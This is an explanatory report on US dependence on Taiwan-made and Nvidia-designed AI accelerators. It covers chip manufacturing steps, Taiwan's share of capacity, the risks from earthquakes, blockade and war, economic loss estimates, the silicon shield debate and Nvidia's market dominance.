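# US Dependence on Taiwan-Made and Nvidia-Designed AI Chips, and the Effort to Make Them in America

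## How an AI chip is made and who makes each part

AI accelerators are specialized chips that do the arithmetic behind modern AI models. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of them. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactures nearly all of them, and most of its factories are in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Democratic and Republican administrations have both treated this dependence as a danger. Since 2022 they have used subsidies, tariffs and a trade agreement to bring chip factories to the United States, and restricted what China may buy.

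The small number of suppliers also matters to people who want to regulate AI. One approach, compute governance, is to steer or limit AI development by controlling the chips it needs or gathering information about them. Such a policy could be applied at any of the companies or countries that a chip passes through on its way to a data center.

### From a design to a server

Rubin is the graphics processing unit (GPU) in Nvidia's current Vera Rubin systems. To design a chip like this, engineers first describe in code what each part should do. Design programs then turn the code into a network of logic gates, place the gates on the silicon, route the wires between them and simulate the result. Three suppliers dominate this software: Synopsys and Cadence, both in California, and Siemens EDA, a German-owned business based in the US. The programs follow rules that each manufacturer supplies for its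 own manufacturing process, so a finished layout works only with that process. To move Rubin from TSMC to Samsung, Nvidia would have to redo much of the physical design.

Nvidia, based in Santa Clara, California, designs its chips but has no factory to make them. In January 2026 it had about 42,000 employees in 38 countries, 31,000 of them in research and development, according to its *2026 Annual Report* (2026). A factory that makes chips on silicon wafers is called a fab, and a company like Nvidia that designs chips and pays others to make them is called a fabless designer. A company that makes chips to other companies' designs, such as TSMC, is called a foundry. Intel developed under the older model, in which one company designs its chips and makes them in its own fabs.

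The layout then goes onto masks, plates that each carry the pattern for one layer of the chip. A chip like Rubin needs dozens of them. TSMC makes the masks for its newest processes largely in its own workshops in Taiwan, using blanks mainly from two Japanese firms, Hoya and AGC. Fixing a design error found after this point requires new masks and delays the chip by months.

In the fab, TSMC builds the chip in layers on a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon 300 millimeters across. For each layer, machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film, project a mask's pattern onto it, etch away or deposit material according to the pattern, and polish the surface flat. Completing all the layers takes roughly three months. The finest layers need EUV lithography, which prints with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines.

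TSMC makes Rubin on its 3-nanometer process, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. The name "3-nanometer" refers to a process node, or generation of manufacturing technology, and no longer measures any part of the chip. OECD's *The chip landscape*, a survey of the world's fabs, says that below about 14 nanometers, new generations have owed more to transistor architecture and marketing than to simple shrinkage.

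The leading edge means the newest nodes in volume production at a given date. Nvidia's newest accelerator, Rubin, has been one generation behind the newest node on sale since early 2026. Intel and Samsung both had 2-nanometer devices on the market in the first quarter, ahead of TSMC, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). TSMC booked its first 2-nanometer revenue in the second quarter.

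TSMC cuts each finished wafer into dies, which all carry the same pattern, and the yield is the share of dies that work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that a 3-nanometer wafer sells for about $20,000 and provides dozens of usable accelerator dies. At that price, if a wafer had room for 60 large dies, each working die would cost $333 if they all worked and $667 if half failed. Rubin has 336 billion transistors on two dies placed side by side, because a lithography machine cannot expose their combined area at once.

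Eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit next to the dies and feed them data. SK Hynix and Samsung make these stacks, mostly in South Korea. Nvidia also buys memory from the American firm Micron, though the chip research firm SemiAnalysis judged, before shipments began, that Micron was "effectively out of the picture" for Rubin's memory.

TSMC then joins dies and memory closely enough for them to work as one chip, a step called advanced packaging. Its main method for AI chips is CoWoS, short for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate. TSMC does most of this packaging in Taiwan. The substrate underneath is a small, dense circuit board that Nvidia's suppliers make in Japan and Taiwan. Nvidia's other Taiwanese partners at this stage include the substrate maker Kinsus, the packaging firm SPIL and the testing firm KYEC. Epoch AI estimates that about ten weeks pass between a finished wafer and the sale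 of a finished accelerator, and that packaging, final assembly and testing take about eight of those weeks. Nvidia has begun to pay for more of this capacity itself. Uko (2026), in *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity*, describes billion-dollar deals with six suppliers of substrates, packaging, testing and optical parts, with the extra supply due in 2027 and 2028.

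In the last step, server assembly, Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron build the accelerators into racks the size of a large refrigerator, each with 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors. All three are Taiwanese companies with plants in several countries. *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* (박, 2026) reported from a company conference in Washington that Nvidia was shipping more than 1,000 of these racks a month by December 2026. That is more than 72,000 GPUs and 576,000 memory stacks a month. Nvidia counts 150 supply-chain partners for Vera Rubin in Taiwan alone, and more than 350 factories across 30 countries.

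Taiwan's role in this chain is overwhelmingly manufacturing. Its server makers also design boards and cooling, and Alchip, a Taiwanese design-services firm, helps Amazon with its Trainium accelerators. But the architecture of the leading accelerators comes from American companies, namely Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. A factory in Arizona would therefore replace some of Taiwan's manufacturing but would not reduce dependence on Nvidia.

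### How much of the world's chipmaking is in Taiwan

Taiwan's share of the world's chip production ranges from under a fifth to nearly all, depending on which chips are counted. The broadest measure is wafer capacity for all chips, including the cheap ones that control motors and power supplies. Taiwan had about 18 percent of that capacity in 2020 and China had 22.8 percent, according to industry data in eeNews Europe's *Europe down to 7.2% of global chip production*. China now has a large lead in mature logic chips (20 nanometers and above), whose production lines cannot make modern AI accelerators. In September 2025 it had capacity for 4.23 million wafers a month of these chips, against Taiwan's 2.48 million, according to the OECD, which converts all wafers to an 8-inch standard.

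The press more often quotes TSMC's share of foundry revenue, which reached a record 72.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Its share for all of 2025 was 69.9 percent, up from 64.4 percent in 2024, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market* (2026). Its rivals Samsung and China's SMIC had 5.9 percent and 5.4 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce figures in 金融界's *TrendForce：二季度全球前十大晶圆代工厂合计产值接近534.9亿美元 再创新高* (2026).

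TSMC's 72.5 percent share of revenue is a poor measure of how much chipmaking happens in Taiwan, though. It includes what TSMC makes in Japan, China and the United States, and leaves out the chips that Intel makes for itself. It also gives extra weight to TSMC's expensive advanced wafers. IDC (2026), another research firm, forecasts a 44 percent share for TSMC in 2026 using a broader "Foundry 2.0" category, which adds integrated manufacturers other than memory makers.

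Taiwan's share of advanced chip capacity depends on which chips count as advanced. The OECD's category of advanced logic covers all nodes under 20 nanometers, some of them more than a decade old. In September 2025, Taiwan had capacity for 1.55 million wafers a month in that category, the United States 0.84 million and China 0.39 million. Taiwan therefore had less than twice the American capacity by this measure, although it is often said to make over 90 percent of advanced chips. Much of the American capacity is in Intel fabs that make Intel's own processors and on lines too old to make any current accelerator.

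Taiwan's share is larger under narrower definitions of advanced capacity. TrendForce estimated that in 2023 Taiwan had 68 percent of world capacity at 16/14 nanometers and below, and 80 percent of capacity that uses EUV, according to van Gerven's *Taiwan continues to dominate the leading edge*. For 5 nanometers and below, the range that current accelerators need, Epoch AI's model assumes that TSMC's share is 85 to 95 percent, based on analysts' estimates. That figure too includes TSMC's fabs outside Taiwan.

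The share is highest for AI accelerators alone. Nearly the entire world supply goes through TSMC, mostly in Taiwan, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. The main exception is the Ascend chips of China's Huawei, which come from a separate manufacturing chain and made up roughly 6 percent of AI chips in 2025. Yet accelerators use only a small part of the advanced fabs' capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used about 12 percent of the world's 3-to-5-nanometer logic dies in 2025, but over 90 percent of its CoWoS packaging and HBM. Phones and personal computers use much of the remaining advanced logic wafers.

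In 2019, Taiwan had 92 percent of the world's capacity for making logic chips at nodes below 10 nanometers, and South Korea had the other 8 percent, according to a 2021 report by the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade body. Only TSMC and Samsung ran such nodes in volume at the time. Politicians and journalists often say that Taiwan makes 92 percent of the world's most advanced chips, but the figure is out of date. Intel has since brought comparable nodes into production, and TSMC has started to make 4-nanometer chips in Arizona. *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry* (Klingler-Vidra, 2026) puts TSMC's share of the most advanced chips at more than 90 percent. For the newest nodes, that is plausible as TSMC's share but too high as Taiwan's.

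### Why so few companies make advanced chips

Cost is a large part of why few companies make advanced chips. An advanced logic fab costs around $20 billion, most of it for machines that lose their value within several years. Spread over five years at 50,000 wafers a month, that adds about $6,700 to the cost of each wafer, which sells for about $20,000. If the fab runs at half that volume, it adds about $13,300. Only a company with enough orders to keep its fabs full can afford to build the next one. The OECD finds that advanced logic fabs are already larger than others, averaging 72,000 wafers a month compared with 47,000 for mature logic, and that rising equipment costs are pushing the size up. Only 48 fabs in its database can make advanced logic.

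The foundry that runs the most wafers also tends to learn fastest how to reduce defects, because engineers find the causes by running wafers and studying the failures. In the simplest model of yield, the share of working dies is e^(−A×D), where A is the area of the die in square centimeters and D is the average number of defects per square centimeter. With 0.2 defects per square centimeter, about 20 percent of large accelerator dies of 8 square centimeters work. Halving the defects to 0.1 raises the share to about 45 percent. For a phone chip of 1 square centimeter, the same improvement raises the share only from 82 to 90 percent. Real designs do somewhat better, because designers can switch off a faulty part of a large chip and sell the rest. Phone chips can go first on a new process, and their sales can fund the defect reduction that large accelerators need. TSMC has both kinds of customer.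 TrendForce reports that market observers believe Nvidia is now its largest customer, with 19 percent of revenue, followed by Apple.

TSMC could pool all these orders because it was set up to make chips for other companies and sell none of its own. Morris Chang, a former Texas Instruments executive, founded it in 1987 with money from Taiwan's government and the Dutch electronics firm Philips. At the time, most chip companies owned fabs, and a newcomer without one had to rent spare capacity from a potential competitor. TSMC let people start chip companies without relying on a competitor or raising money for a factory. Nvidia, founded in 1993, was one of those companies. Each new designer's orders helped TSMC afford the next node and attract more designers. Haver Analytics, an economic data firm, attributes Taiwan's lead to early specialization, rapid scaling and the protection of customers'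 designs. That protection is important because Nvidia and AMD give their most valuable secrets to the same manufacturer.

Suppliers and engineers then gathered around the fabs. TSMC's main sites, in Hsinchu, Taichung and Tainan on Taiwan's west coast, are within a few hours' travel of each other and of many of the firms that supply chemicals, repair machines, and package and test chips. The people who can fix a faulty process are therefore close by. Other countries show a similar pattern. According to the OECD, domestic companies own most of the capacity in all five of the largest chipmaking economies, and one explanation it offers is that they know the local rules and suppliers. TSMC still does its leading-edge research and pilot runs in Taiwan, as Haver Analytics points out, so a new manufacturing process matures there before it goes abroad.

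Taiwan's position was not inevitable. Intel had the world's most advanced process until the mid-2010s and lost its lead through its own delays. It planned to release its 10-nanometer node around 2016 but did not ship it in quantity until 2019. TSMC's 7-nanometer node, which had a similar transistor density, reached volume production in 2018. In 2020 Intel announced that its next node would also be late. GlobalFoundries, the largest American foundry, gave up on 7 nanometers in 2018 because of the expense, and its customer AMD moved its most advanced chips to TSMC. That left two companies making the most advanced chips just as demand for AI chips began to climb. If Intel had kept to its schedule, the United States would have had a leading-edge manufacturer throughout, although Nvidia might not have used it because Intel made very few chips for other companies in those years.

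### The American share

The United States had 37 percent of the world's chipmaking capacity in 1990 and 12 percent in 2020, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association. eeNews Europe published a slightly lower figure for 2020, 10.6 percent, down from 12.6 percent in 2015. The American share fell because companies and governments in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and later China built new factories much faster, not because American factories closed en masse.

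The decline may now be reversing. According to Kotasthane's (2025) reading of the OECD's charts in *The Chip Landscape*, fabs that companies are planning or building would increase American capacity by 81 percent, the fastest growth of any large producer, and Taiwan's by 10 percent. But much of the American increase has little to do with the logic dies in AI accelerators. The companies adding the most capacity are Micron, which makes memory, and Texas Instruments, which makes analog and other older kinds of chips, followed by TSMC.

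In advanced logic alone, the OECD counts 0.62 million wafers a month of additional capacity in the United States and 0.47 million in Taiwan. If companies build all of it, Taiwan will still lead, by 2.02 million to 1.46 million. SemiMedia's *Global chip capacity shifts as U.S. advanced node share seen reaching 28%* (2025) reported that TrendForce expects a wider gap on its own definition of advanced nodes, with about 55 percent of world capacity in Taiwan and 28 percent in the United States by 2030. TrendForce had earlier forecast a US share of 17 percent in 2027. Both sets of figures include unfinished fabs, and chipmakers often postpone a fab when demand weakens or a subsidy falls through.

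## What would happen if Taiwan's chip factories stopped

The cost of an interruption to Taiwan's chip production depends mostly on how long it lasts and whether the fabs survive it. Earthquakes have stopped TSMC's production for days, but a blockade could stop it for months and a war could stop it for years.

### Earthquakes

On April 3, 2024, a magnitude 7.2 earthquake struck off Taiwan's east coast. Within ten hours TSMC had recovered more than 70 percent of its fab equipment, and more than 80 percent in its newest fabs, according to Chen and Lin of the trade publication DIGITIMES Asia. The fabs kept their power and the EUV machines were not damaged. All of TSMC's fabs were running normally within three days, according to TrendForce's *TSMC to Recognize NTD 3 Billion Earthquake Loss* (2024). The NTD 3 billion loss, about $92 million, was net of insurance.

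A weaker earthquake on January 21, 2025, cost TSMC more. It had a magnitude of 6.4 and struck southern Taiwan, closer to the fabs in Tainan. TSMC evacuated staff and halted production at its central and southern sites. Up to 20,000 wafers may have been affected, according to the German site ComputerBase, cited in Tom's Hardware's *Earthquake may have affected 20,000 TSMC wafers*. TSMC (2025) gave no count but said that it had to scrap some wafers and that the fabs had no structural damage. Normal production resumed within a few days, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Expects Q1 Revenue at Lower End of Guidance due to Earthquake* (2025). After insurance, TSMC lost NT$5.3 billion, less than 2 percent of its January revenue.

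Scrapped wafers can delay customers longer than the shutdown itself. If an earthquake ruins a wafer in its final week in the fab, TSMC has to start again from bare silicon, and the customer waits another three months.

Both earthquakes left the buildings and utilities intact, so they are poor evidence of what a stronger one directly under Hsinchu or Tainan would do. TSMC warns investors that most of its plants, and those of many suppliers, are in areas prone to natural disasters and could run short of electricity or water.

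### A blockade or a quarantine

Taiwan imports roughly 98 percent of its energy, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank (FDD 2025). Natural gas generates 48 percent of its electricity and coal 35 percent. Taiwan stores enough gas for 12 days and coal for 40, according to *The Iran Conflict Illuminates Taiwan's Unique Energy Security Challenge*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank. Its 140 days of crude oil help little because oil generates so little of its electricity. TSMC alone uses 9 percent of the island's electricity, a share that CSIS expects to reach 15 percent around 2030.

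The US and Israeli attack on Iran in 2026 partly tested these reserves. Iran's retaliation damaged gas plants in Qatar and disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. Qatar had supplied a third of Taiwan's gas and 86 percent of its helium, which fabs use for cooling and leak detection, according to *Crisis in the Strait of Hormuz* (Simorre 2026). Taiwan avoided blackouts because other exporters, including the United States and Australia, sent cargoes, some originally bound for Japan and South Korea. Taiwan's state gas importer expected extra costs of about $6.5 billion by the middle of the year.

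Helium prices nearly doubled in some cases, but TSMC told Simorre that it saw "no significant impact at this stage." TSMC had expanded its helium recycling after earlier shortages, and recovery rates can reach 80 to 90 percent. Smaller chipmakers, many without recycling equipment, faced longer delivery times and thinner margins. Taiwan had no helium stockpile, and members of its chip industry association began to run short in the third week of the war, according to Tom's Hardware. The Global Taiwan Institute (2026) found that South Korea was closer than Taiwan to running out of helium, bromine and naphtha, although it bought a much smaller share of its gas from Qatar.

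Pat Gelsinger, a former chief executive of Intel, warned in July that a disruption to Taiwan's energy supply could devastate the world economy. Taiwan's economy ministry dismissed the concern and said the chip supply chain was resilient, according to Focus Taiwan's *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning* (2026). The Hormuz crisis suggests that Taiwan can cope with losing one distant supplier, but it is weak evidence about a blockade, which would also stop replacement cargoes.

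CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025) presented 26 war games set in 2028. CSIS first worked out what would happen if no ships reached Taiwan. Coal would run out in the ninth week, and electricity would fall to 20 percent of normal, enough only for emergency services. According to Defense News's (2025) report on the study, all manufacturing, including chipmaking, would stop at that level. TSMC alone normally uses almost half as much electricity as would remain. With larger inventories and other preparations, Taiwan would still have about 80 percent of its normal electricity in week eight.

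The outcome was better when the United States escorted convoys. In one such game, electricity fell to 35 percent and then recovered fully within 20 weeks, but Taiwan and the United States lost more than a hundred merchant ships, dozens of warships and hundreds of aircraft. Even a successful defense could leave the fabs short of power for weeks. Fuel convoys would help much less if China bombed the grid.

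China could also apply pressure without declaring a blockade. A quarantine, unlike a blockade, is not an act of war under international law, as Scott Swift, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, explained at the CSIS launch. Because China regards Taiwan as its own territory, it could present inspections of ships as the enforcement of Chinese law. According to the Taipei Times (2025), a 2025 FDD exercise on this kind of slow pressure found that cutting gas imports to a trickle would halve Taiwan's grid capacity and force the government to choose between hospitals and other public services and industry, including TSMC. China could tighten or relax the inspections from week to week, which would make it hard for other countries to decide when to respond.

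### A war

The fabs might not survive a war. Many military targets in Taiwan are near economic centers, and Bloomberg Economics (2026) judges that damage to the fabs may be unavoidable even with precise weapons. Cyberattacks could cut off the fabs' power and water, and engineers may be unwilling to work under bombardment. Replacing a destroyed fab would take years and require EUV machines from ASML, which builds only a limited number each year.

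Even an undamaged fab could be useless to new owners. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) says TSMC relies on lithography machines from the Netherlands and Japan, specialty chemicals from Japan, and design software and intellectual property from the United States, Europe and South Korea. The machines also need regular maintenance with the suppliers' parts and software. If those suppliers withdrew, production would decline as stocks ran out and machines broke down, and the new owners would have few ways to repair them. Nvidia and the other American designers could also refuse to send any more chip designs.

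### Estimates of the economic loss

In the newest large estimate, published in February 2026, Bloomberg Economics calculated that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6 percent of world output. A blockade would cost 5.3 percent. The model combines the shocks from missing chips, lost trade and falling financial markets.

| | Blockade | War |
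|---|---|---|
| Output of advanced electronics | −60% | −75% outside China |
| Output of other goods that need chips | −30% | −65% outside China |
| US–China trade | 50% tariffs | None |
| Rise in financial uncertainty | 2 standard deviations | 5 standard deviations |
| World GDP, first year | −5.3% | −9.6% |
| US GDP | −3.2% | −6.6% |
| China's GDP | −8.9% | −11% |
| Taiwan's GDP | −12.5% | −40% (assumed) |

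Bloomberg Economics estimates the chip shortage from 2024 capacity, when Taiwan had 62 percent of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic chips and 31 percent for less advanced ones. It assumes that factories cut output in proportion to the missing chips, so a carmaker with 70 percent of its chips makes 70 percent of its cars. If every factory that needs chips stopped completely, the cost of a war would exceed 15 percent of world GDP. Stockpiles would lower the cost. The model assumes that the war and the blockade each last a full year, to make them easier to compare, though Bloomberg Economics thinks a war of a few months is plausible and a blockade would end much sooner.

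Bloomberg's previous estimate, which The Columbian carried in January 2024, was that a war would cost about $10 trillion. It assumed a larger fall in advanced electronics, 85 percent, because fighting would also cut off much of South Korea's production. The newer total is slightly higher even though it assumes a smaller fall.

Both totals include the other effects of a war, so neither measures the value of Taiwan's chips alone. Bloomberg attributes most of the loss in a blockade to missing chips, with trade tensions second. For a war, Asia Business Daily's *If War Breaks Out, Korea's Economy Could Shrink 23%* attributes 15.5 percentage points of South Korea's 23% loss to chips, 6 to trade and 1.5 to finance.

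Moving fabs out of Taiwan would prevent only part of the loss that Bloomberg's model attributes to missing chips, which for South Korea is 15.5 points. When an industry suffers from both missing chips and lost trade, the model counts only the larger loss. If the chips were available, the industry would still lose the trade, and the model would count that loss instead. Bloomberg does not publish how much of the loss would remain.

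### What AI developers would lose

GDP over one year is a poor guide to what would happen to AI. Data centers would keep running on the chips they already have, and developers would lose most of the new ones. After T years the world's installed computing power would be roughly

S(1−r)^T + (1−t)PT

where S is today's stock, r is the share of it that owners retire each year, P is the new supply in a normal year and t is Taiwan's share of that supply. The first term is what remains of the old chips, and the second is what factories outside Taiwan have added.

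Suppose, for illustration, that today's stock of AI chips is 100, that a normal year adds another 100, and that owners retire 10 percent of the old chips each year. Taiwan's share of AI accelerators, t, is higher than the 62 percent Bloomberg gives for all advanced logic, and is probably closer to 90 percent.

| Years after the fabs stop | No interruption | Taiwan's share 62% | Taiwan's share 90% |
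|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 190 | 128 | 100 |
| 2 | 281 | 157 | 101 |
| 3 | 373 | 187 | 103 |

If Taiwan's share is 90 percent, the remaining factories make just enough chips to replace those that wear out, and the world's AI computing power stops growing. After two years it is 36 percent of what it would have been. This result depends heavily on how fast the stock was growing, and would be 50 percent if a normal year added only 50 for every 100 in the starting stock. Short interruptions do much less damage. Losing three days of production, as in April 2024, would reduce the stock at the end of the first year by less than half a percent, not counting scrapped wafers.

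The formula understates the loss because it holds yearly supply constant, although chipmakers are expanding and each generation of accelerators is faster. If supply would have doubled in the second year, the uninterrupted stock would be 381 instead of 281. The formula also ignores that owners would keep old chips longer in a shortage, which would reduce the loss. If they retired none, the stock after two years would be 120 instead of 101. Developers would also look for ways to get more from their existing hardware, such as better algorithms, which the formula does not count.

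It also leaves out what fabs outside Taiwan could do in an emergency. Accelerators use only about an eighth of the world's 3-to-5-nanometer logic dies, so those fabs could in principle make many more accelerator dies by making fewer phone chips. But only TSMC's foreign fabs could switch quickly, because the chips would have to be redesigned for other foundries. Most of the packaging capacity would also be gone.

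The loss would hurt some AI developers more than others. Companies that already own large data centers could keep training and running models, while newcomers could hardly buy chips at any price. Chinese developers would still have Huawei's accelerators, unless the war damaged that supply too.

### The silicon shield

Many people in Taiwan and Washington believe that the fabs make a war less likely. According to this "silicon shield" argument, China and the United States both need Taiwan's chips, so China will not attack, and the United States will not stand aside if it does.

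China has a lot to lose. In Bloomberg's blockade scenario, its economy shrinks by more than twice the percentage that the American economy does. Yet China's need for the most advanced fabs is declining, partly because other governments have cut off its access. Taiwan put Huawei and SMIC on its own export control list in 2025. Going to war would not deprive China of chips it already cannot buy. 自由時報's *台灣「矽盾」恐失效？* (2026) reported a foreign commentary arguing that Taiwan's "silicon shield" could fail without China ever beating TSMC.

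Economic need may not decide whether China attacks. Xi Jinping treats unification as central to his legacy and the Communist Party's legitimacy, and Bloomberg Economics thinks China might attack despite the risks if it believed Taiwan was about to separate permanently. Pham and Scholten point out that trade did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine.

The risk to Chinese trade also deters China, and that risk would remain even if TSMC moved every fab to Arizona. About $1.3 trillion of Chinese trade passes through the Taiwan Strait, including 58 percent of China's seaborne imports in 2024, according to a CSIS study reported in IANS's *China to face huge economic costs if Taiwan Strait is blocked* (2026).

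The American half of the argument assumes that a country will fight for what it needs, which Goldstein (2026) rejects in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*. He accepts that building fabs in the United States should make the country safer, but argues that protecting Taiwan's fabs cannot justify a war with a nuclear power. He worries that TSMC's American investments may work like a bribe and draw the United States into defending the island. President Trump has questioned the logic of defending Taiwan, and suggested in his 2024 campaign that it should pay for protection. According to Bloomberg, an American intervention would probably lengthen and widen the fighting, so it could destroy the fabs it was meant to protect.

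Even if both countries need the fabs, that need may not deter both of them. Countries have often fought for things they needed, as Japan did when it seized Indonesian oil fields in the Second World War. Pham and Scholten argue that if TSMC could make chips from Taiwanese inputs alone, its fabs would be a reason for China to invade. In their view, Taiwan is protected by TSMC's dependence on foreign suppliers, without whom a captured fab would be worthless. They call this a "silicon testudo," after the Roman formation in which soldiers overlapped their shields.

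This is a better argument than the original, but it covers only one motive for invading, which is to capture the fabs. A government that wants the island for political reasons and would accept losing the fabs has much less reason to hold back, particularly if its rivals would lose more. The argument also gives China little reason to avoid a quarantine, in which it could let chips out and fuel in for as long as Taiwan cooperated.

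The long peace in the Taiwan Strait does not settle the question, because American military power, the losses China would risk in a failed landing, and Chinese patience could each explain it. At the CSIS launch, Swift complained that strategists credit their own policies whenever war doesn't break out, without researching why it didn't.

### Taiwan's limits on moving its newest nodes

Taiwan's government wants to keep the most advanced chip production at home for industrial and security reasons. For years it let chipmakers manufacture abroad only with processes at least one generation behind those in their Taiwanese fabs, a rule officials call "N−1." Under that rule, TSMC could not make 2-nanometer chips in Arizona until its next generation, A16, had entered volume production in Taiwan, which TSMC expected in the second half of 2026.

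Official statements since then have been inconsistent. Around the start of 2025, Data Center Dynamics reported that the government had lifted the restriction, and quoted Economy Minister Kuo Jyh-huei as saying that private companies should make their own decisions. TVBS News' *Taiwan enforces protection rule on TSMC's U.S. investment* (2025) reports that another minister, Liu Chin-ching, told the legislature in March that N−1 would apply to TSMC's latest American investment. Later, Tom's Hardware described a stricter "N−2" rule that officials were considering, which would keep foreign fabs two generations behind.

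The difference could delay a foreign fab by years, depending on when the government counts the generations. In March 2026 the economy ministry let TSMC use its 3-nanometer process at its second fab in Japan, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan government approves TSMC's 3nm upgrade for second Japan fab* (2026). That process was then one generation behind the 2-nanometer process TSMC was introducing in Taiwan. The fab will open in 2028. If the A16 process is in production by then and counts as a separate generation, the gap will be two generations.

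In April 2025, Taiwan's legislature amended Article 22 of its industrial innovation law to expand government review of companies' investments abroad. The old text required approval for investments above NT$1.5 billion (about $46 million). The new text also requires it for certain countries, industries and technologies where an investment could harm national security or economic development (Taipei Times, 2025). The *Industrial Innovation Statute* (Ministry of Economic Affairs, 2025) lets the cabinet decide when the new Article 22 takes effect. Reviews of outbound investment are still uncommon and underdeveloped worldwide, according to *Corporate Double Exposure* (Lee, 2025).

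In practice, Taiwan's government has kept approving TSMC's transfers to its Arizona subsidiary. In July 2026 it approved the sixth, for $20 billion, bringing the total to $44 billion, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC wins approval for US$20 billion investment in Arizona unit* (2026). That is less than a fifth of the roughly $250 billion that TSMC has promised to invest there. If the government continues to approve the money in installments, it will have more chances to object.

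Critics in Taiwan fear that these investments will hollow out the island's most important industry. Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun responded in January 2026, after the trade deal with the United States, that the factories were "an extension and expansion" of the industry and not a relocation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Taiwan Denies US Deal Harms Economy as TSMC Builds Abroad* (2026). In Taipei Times' *Taiwan should diversify* (2026), Glenn Tiffert of Stanford's Hoover Institution advises Taiwan to expand chip production with trusted partners overseas, leaving more resources at home for other industries. TSMC uses a growing share of the island's electricity, which strengthens his case.

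Economy Minister Kung Ming-hsin has offered a different reassurance, that the United States is unlikely to match TSMC's capacity in Taiwan, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity* (2026). The forecasts support this. But Taiwanese who rely on the silicon shield have reason to worry well before the United States matches that capacity, because it would need Taiwan much less once it could make enough advanced chips for its own military and data centers.

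## Dependence on Nvidia and the alternatives to it

Nvidia had about 90 percent of the market for AI accelerators in August 2026, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu, but its share of the world's AI computing power is about three-fifths, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026).

Market share normally means share of revenue. If both figures covered the same chips, a unit of computing power from Nvidia would cost six times as much as one from its rivals. The actual price difference is probably smaller. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8 percent for the quarter that ended in October 2026, so it charges about four times what its products cost to make. Huxiu puts the margin of Nvidia's closest competitor about 20 points lower, which means that company charges a little over twice its costs. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from chips that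 are never sold. Google, for example, uses most of its TPUs (tensor processing units) in its own data centers, so they count toward the world's computing power but not toward accelerator sales.

Estimated shares of computing power are also rough. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts every accelerator into H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip that was most common in 2023 and 2024, by dividing the number of 8-bit operations the accelerator can perform per second by the H100's number. Google's seventh-generation TPU, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s. The method uses peak speeds from specification sheets, which chips rarely reach in practice. Most of Epoch AI's estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5. Epoch AI is most confident about Nvidia, which discloses the most about its sales, and least confident about Amazon.

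Nvidia far outsells every other company that sells accelerators on the open market. Its data center revenue was $107.6 billion in the October quarter, more than double the figure a year earlier. AMD, the second-largest GPU designer, had data center revenue of $6.7 billion in the latest quarter it had reported by August, including sales of ordinary server processors. Huxiu sees the best opportunities for start-ups in inference, the running of finished models. But Chen (2026) reports in *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition* that Nvidia's dominance is spreading from training to inference.

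### What keeps customers with Nvidia

An accelerator needs software that turns a model's arithmetic into instructions for that chip. Nvidia's software is CUDA, which it released in 2007 so that programmers could use its graphics chips for calculations other than graphics. CUDA comes with libraries of ready-made routines, called kernels, for common operations such as multiplying large matrices. Developers built AI frameworks on CUDA for years, which tied many data center operators to Nvidia, according to *Без CUDA никуда?* (2026) on the Russian site ServerNews. A company that changes chips has to replace any kernels it wrote for CUDA, tune the new ones to different memory and networking, and check that its models still give the same results.

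ServerNews, drawing on an article in The Motley Fool, concludes that this advantage is fading. Most developers now write in PyTorch, a framework that began at Meta, and PyTorch calls the routines that suit the chip it is running on. AMD and Google maintain such routines for their own hardware.

The largest developers have the most to gain from switching away from Nvidia. A developer that saved 10 percent on $10 billion of accelerators would save $1 billion, enough to pay a thousand engineers $1 million each to rewrite kernels. A university laboratory with 50 GPUs would save very little and already has working CUDA code, so it will probably stay with Nvidia.

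Nvidia's networking is harder to replace. The largest models do not fit on one accelerator, so developers split them across many, which must exchange results at every step. Nvidia's NVLink connections carry data between the 72 GPUs in a rack many times faster than an ordinary data center network would, so software can treat the rack almost as one large chip. Nvidia also sells the network between racks, a business it expanded by buying the Israeli firm Mellanox in 2020. Networking brought in $8.2 billion in the quarter to October 2025, about a seventh of Nvidia's revenue and 162 percent more than a year before, according to BitcoinMiningStock's *NVIDIA Corporation Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call*.

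Nvidia now designs the whole rack, including the ordinary processors and the switches. SiliconANGLE reports that Nvidia's potential revenue from each gigawatt of data center capacity has risen from about $18 billion with its Hopper generation to $25 billion with Grace Blackwell and $40 billion with Vera Rubin. An unsigned analysis on The Primer Desk argues that Nvidia's lasting profit now comes from the connections and the rack design rather than the GPU itself. Nvidia does not publish margins for each part, so outsiders cannot check this. Selling whole racks makes it harder for a customer to swap out one component, but it also speeds up installation. The big cloud companies brought Vera Rubin into production in about a month, half the time Grace Blackwell took, according to *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026).

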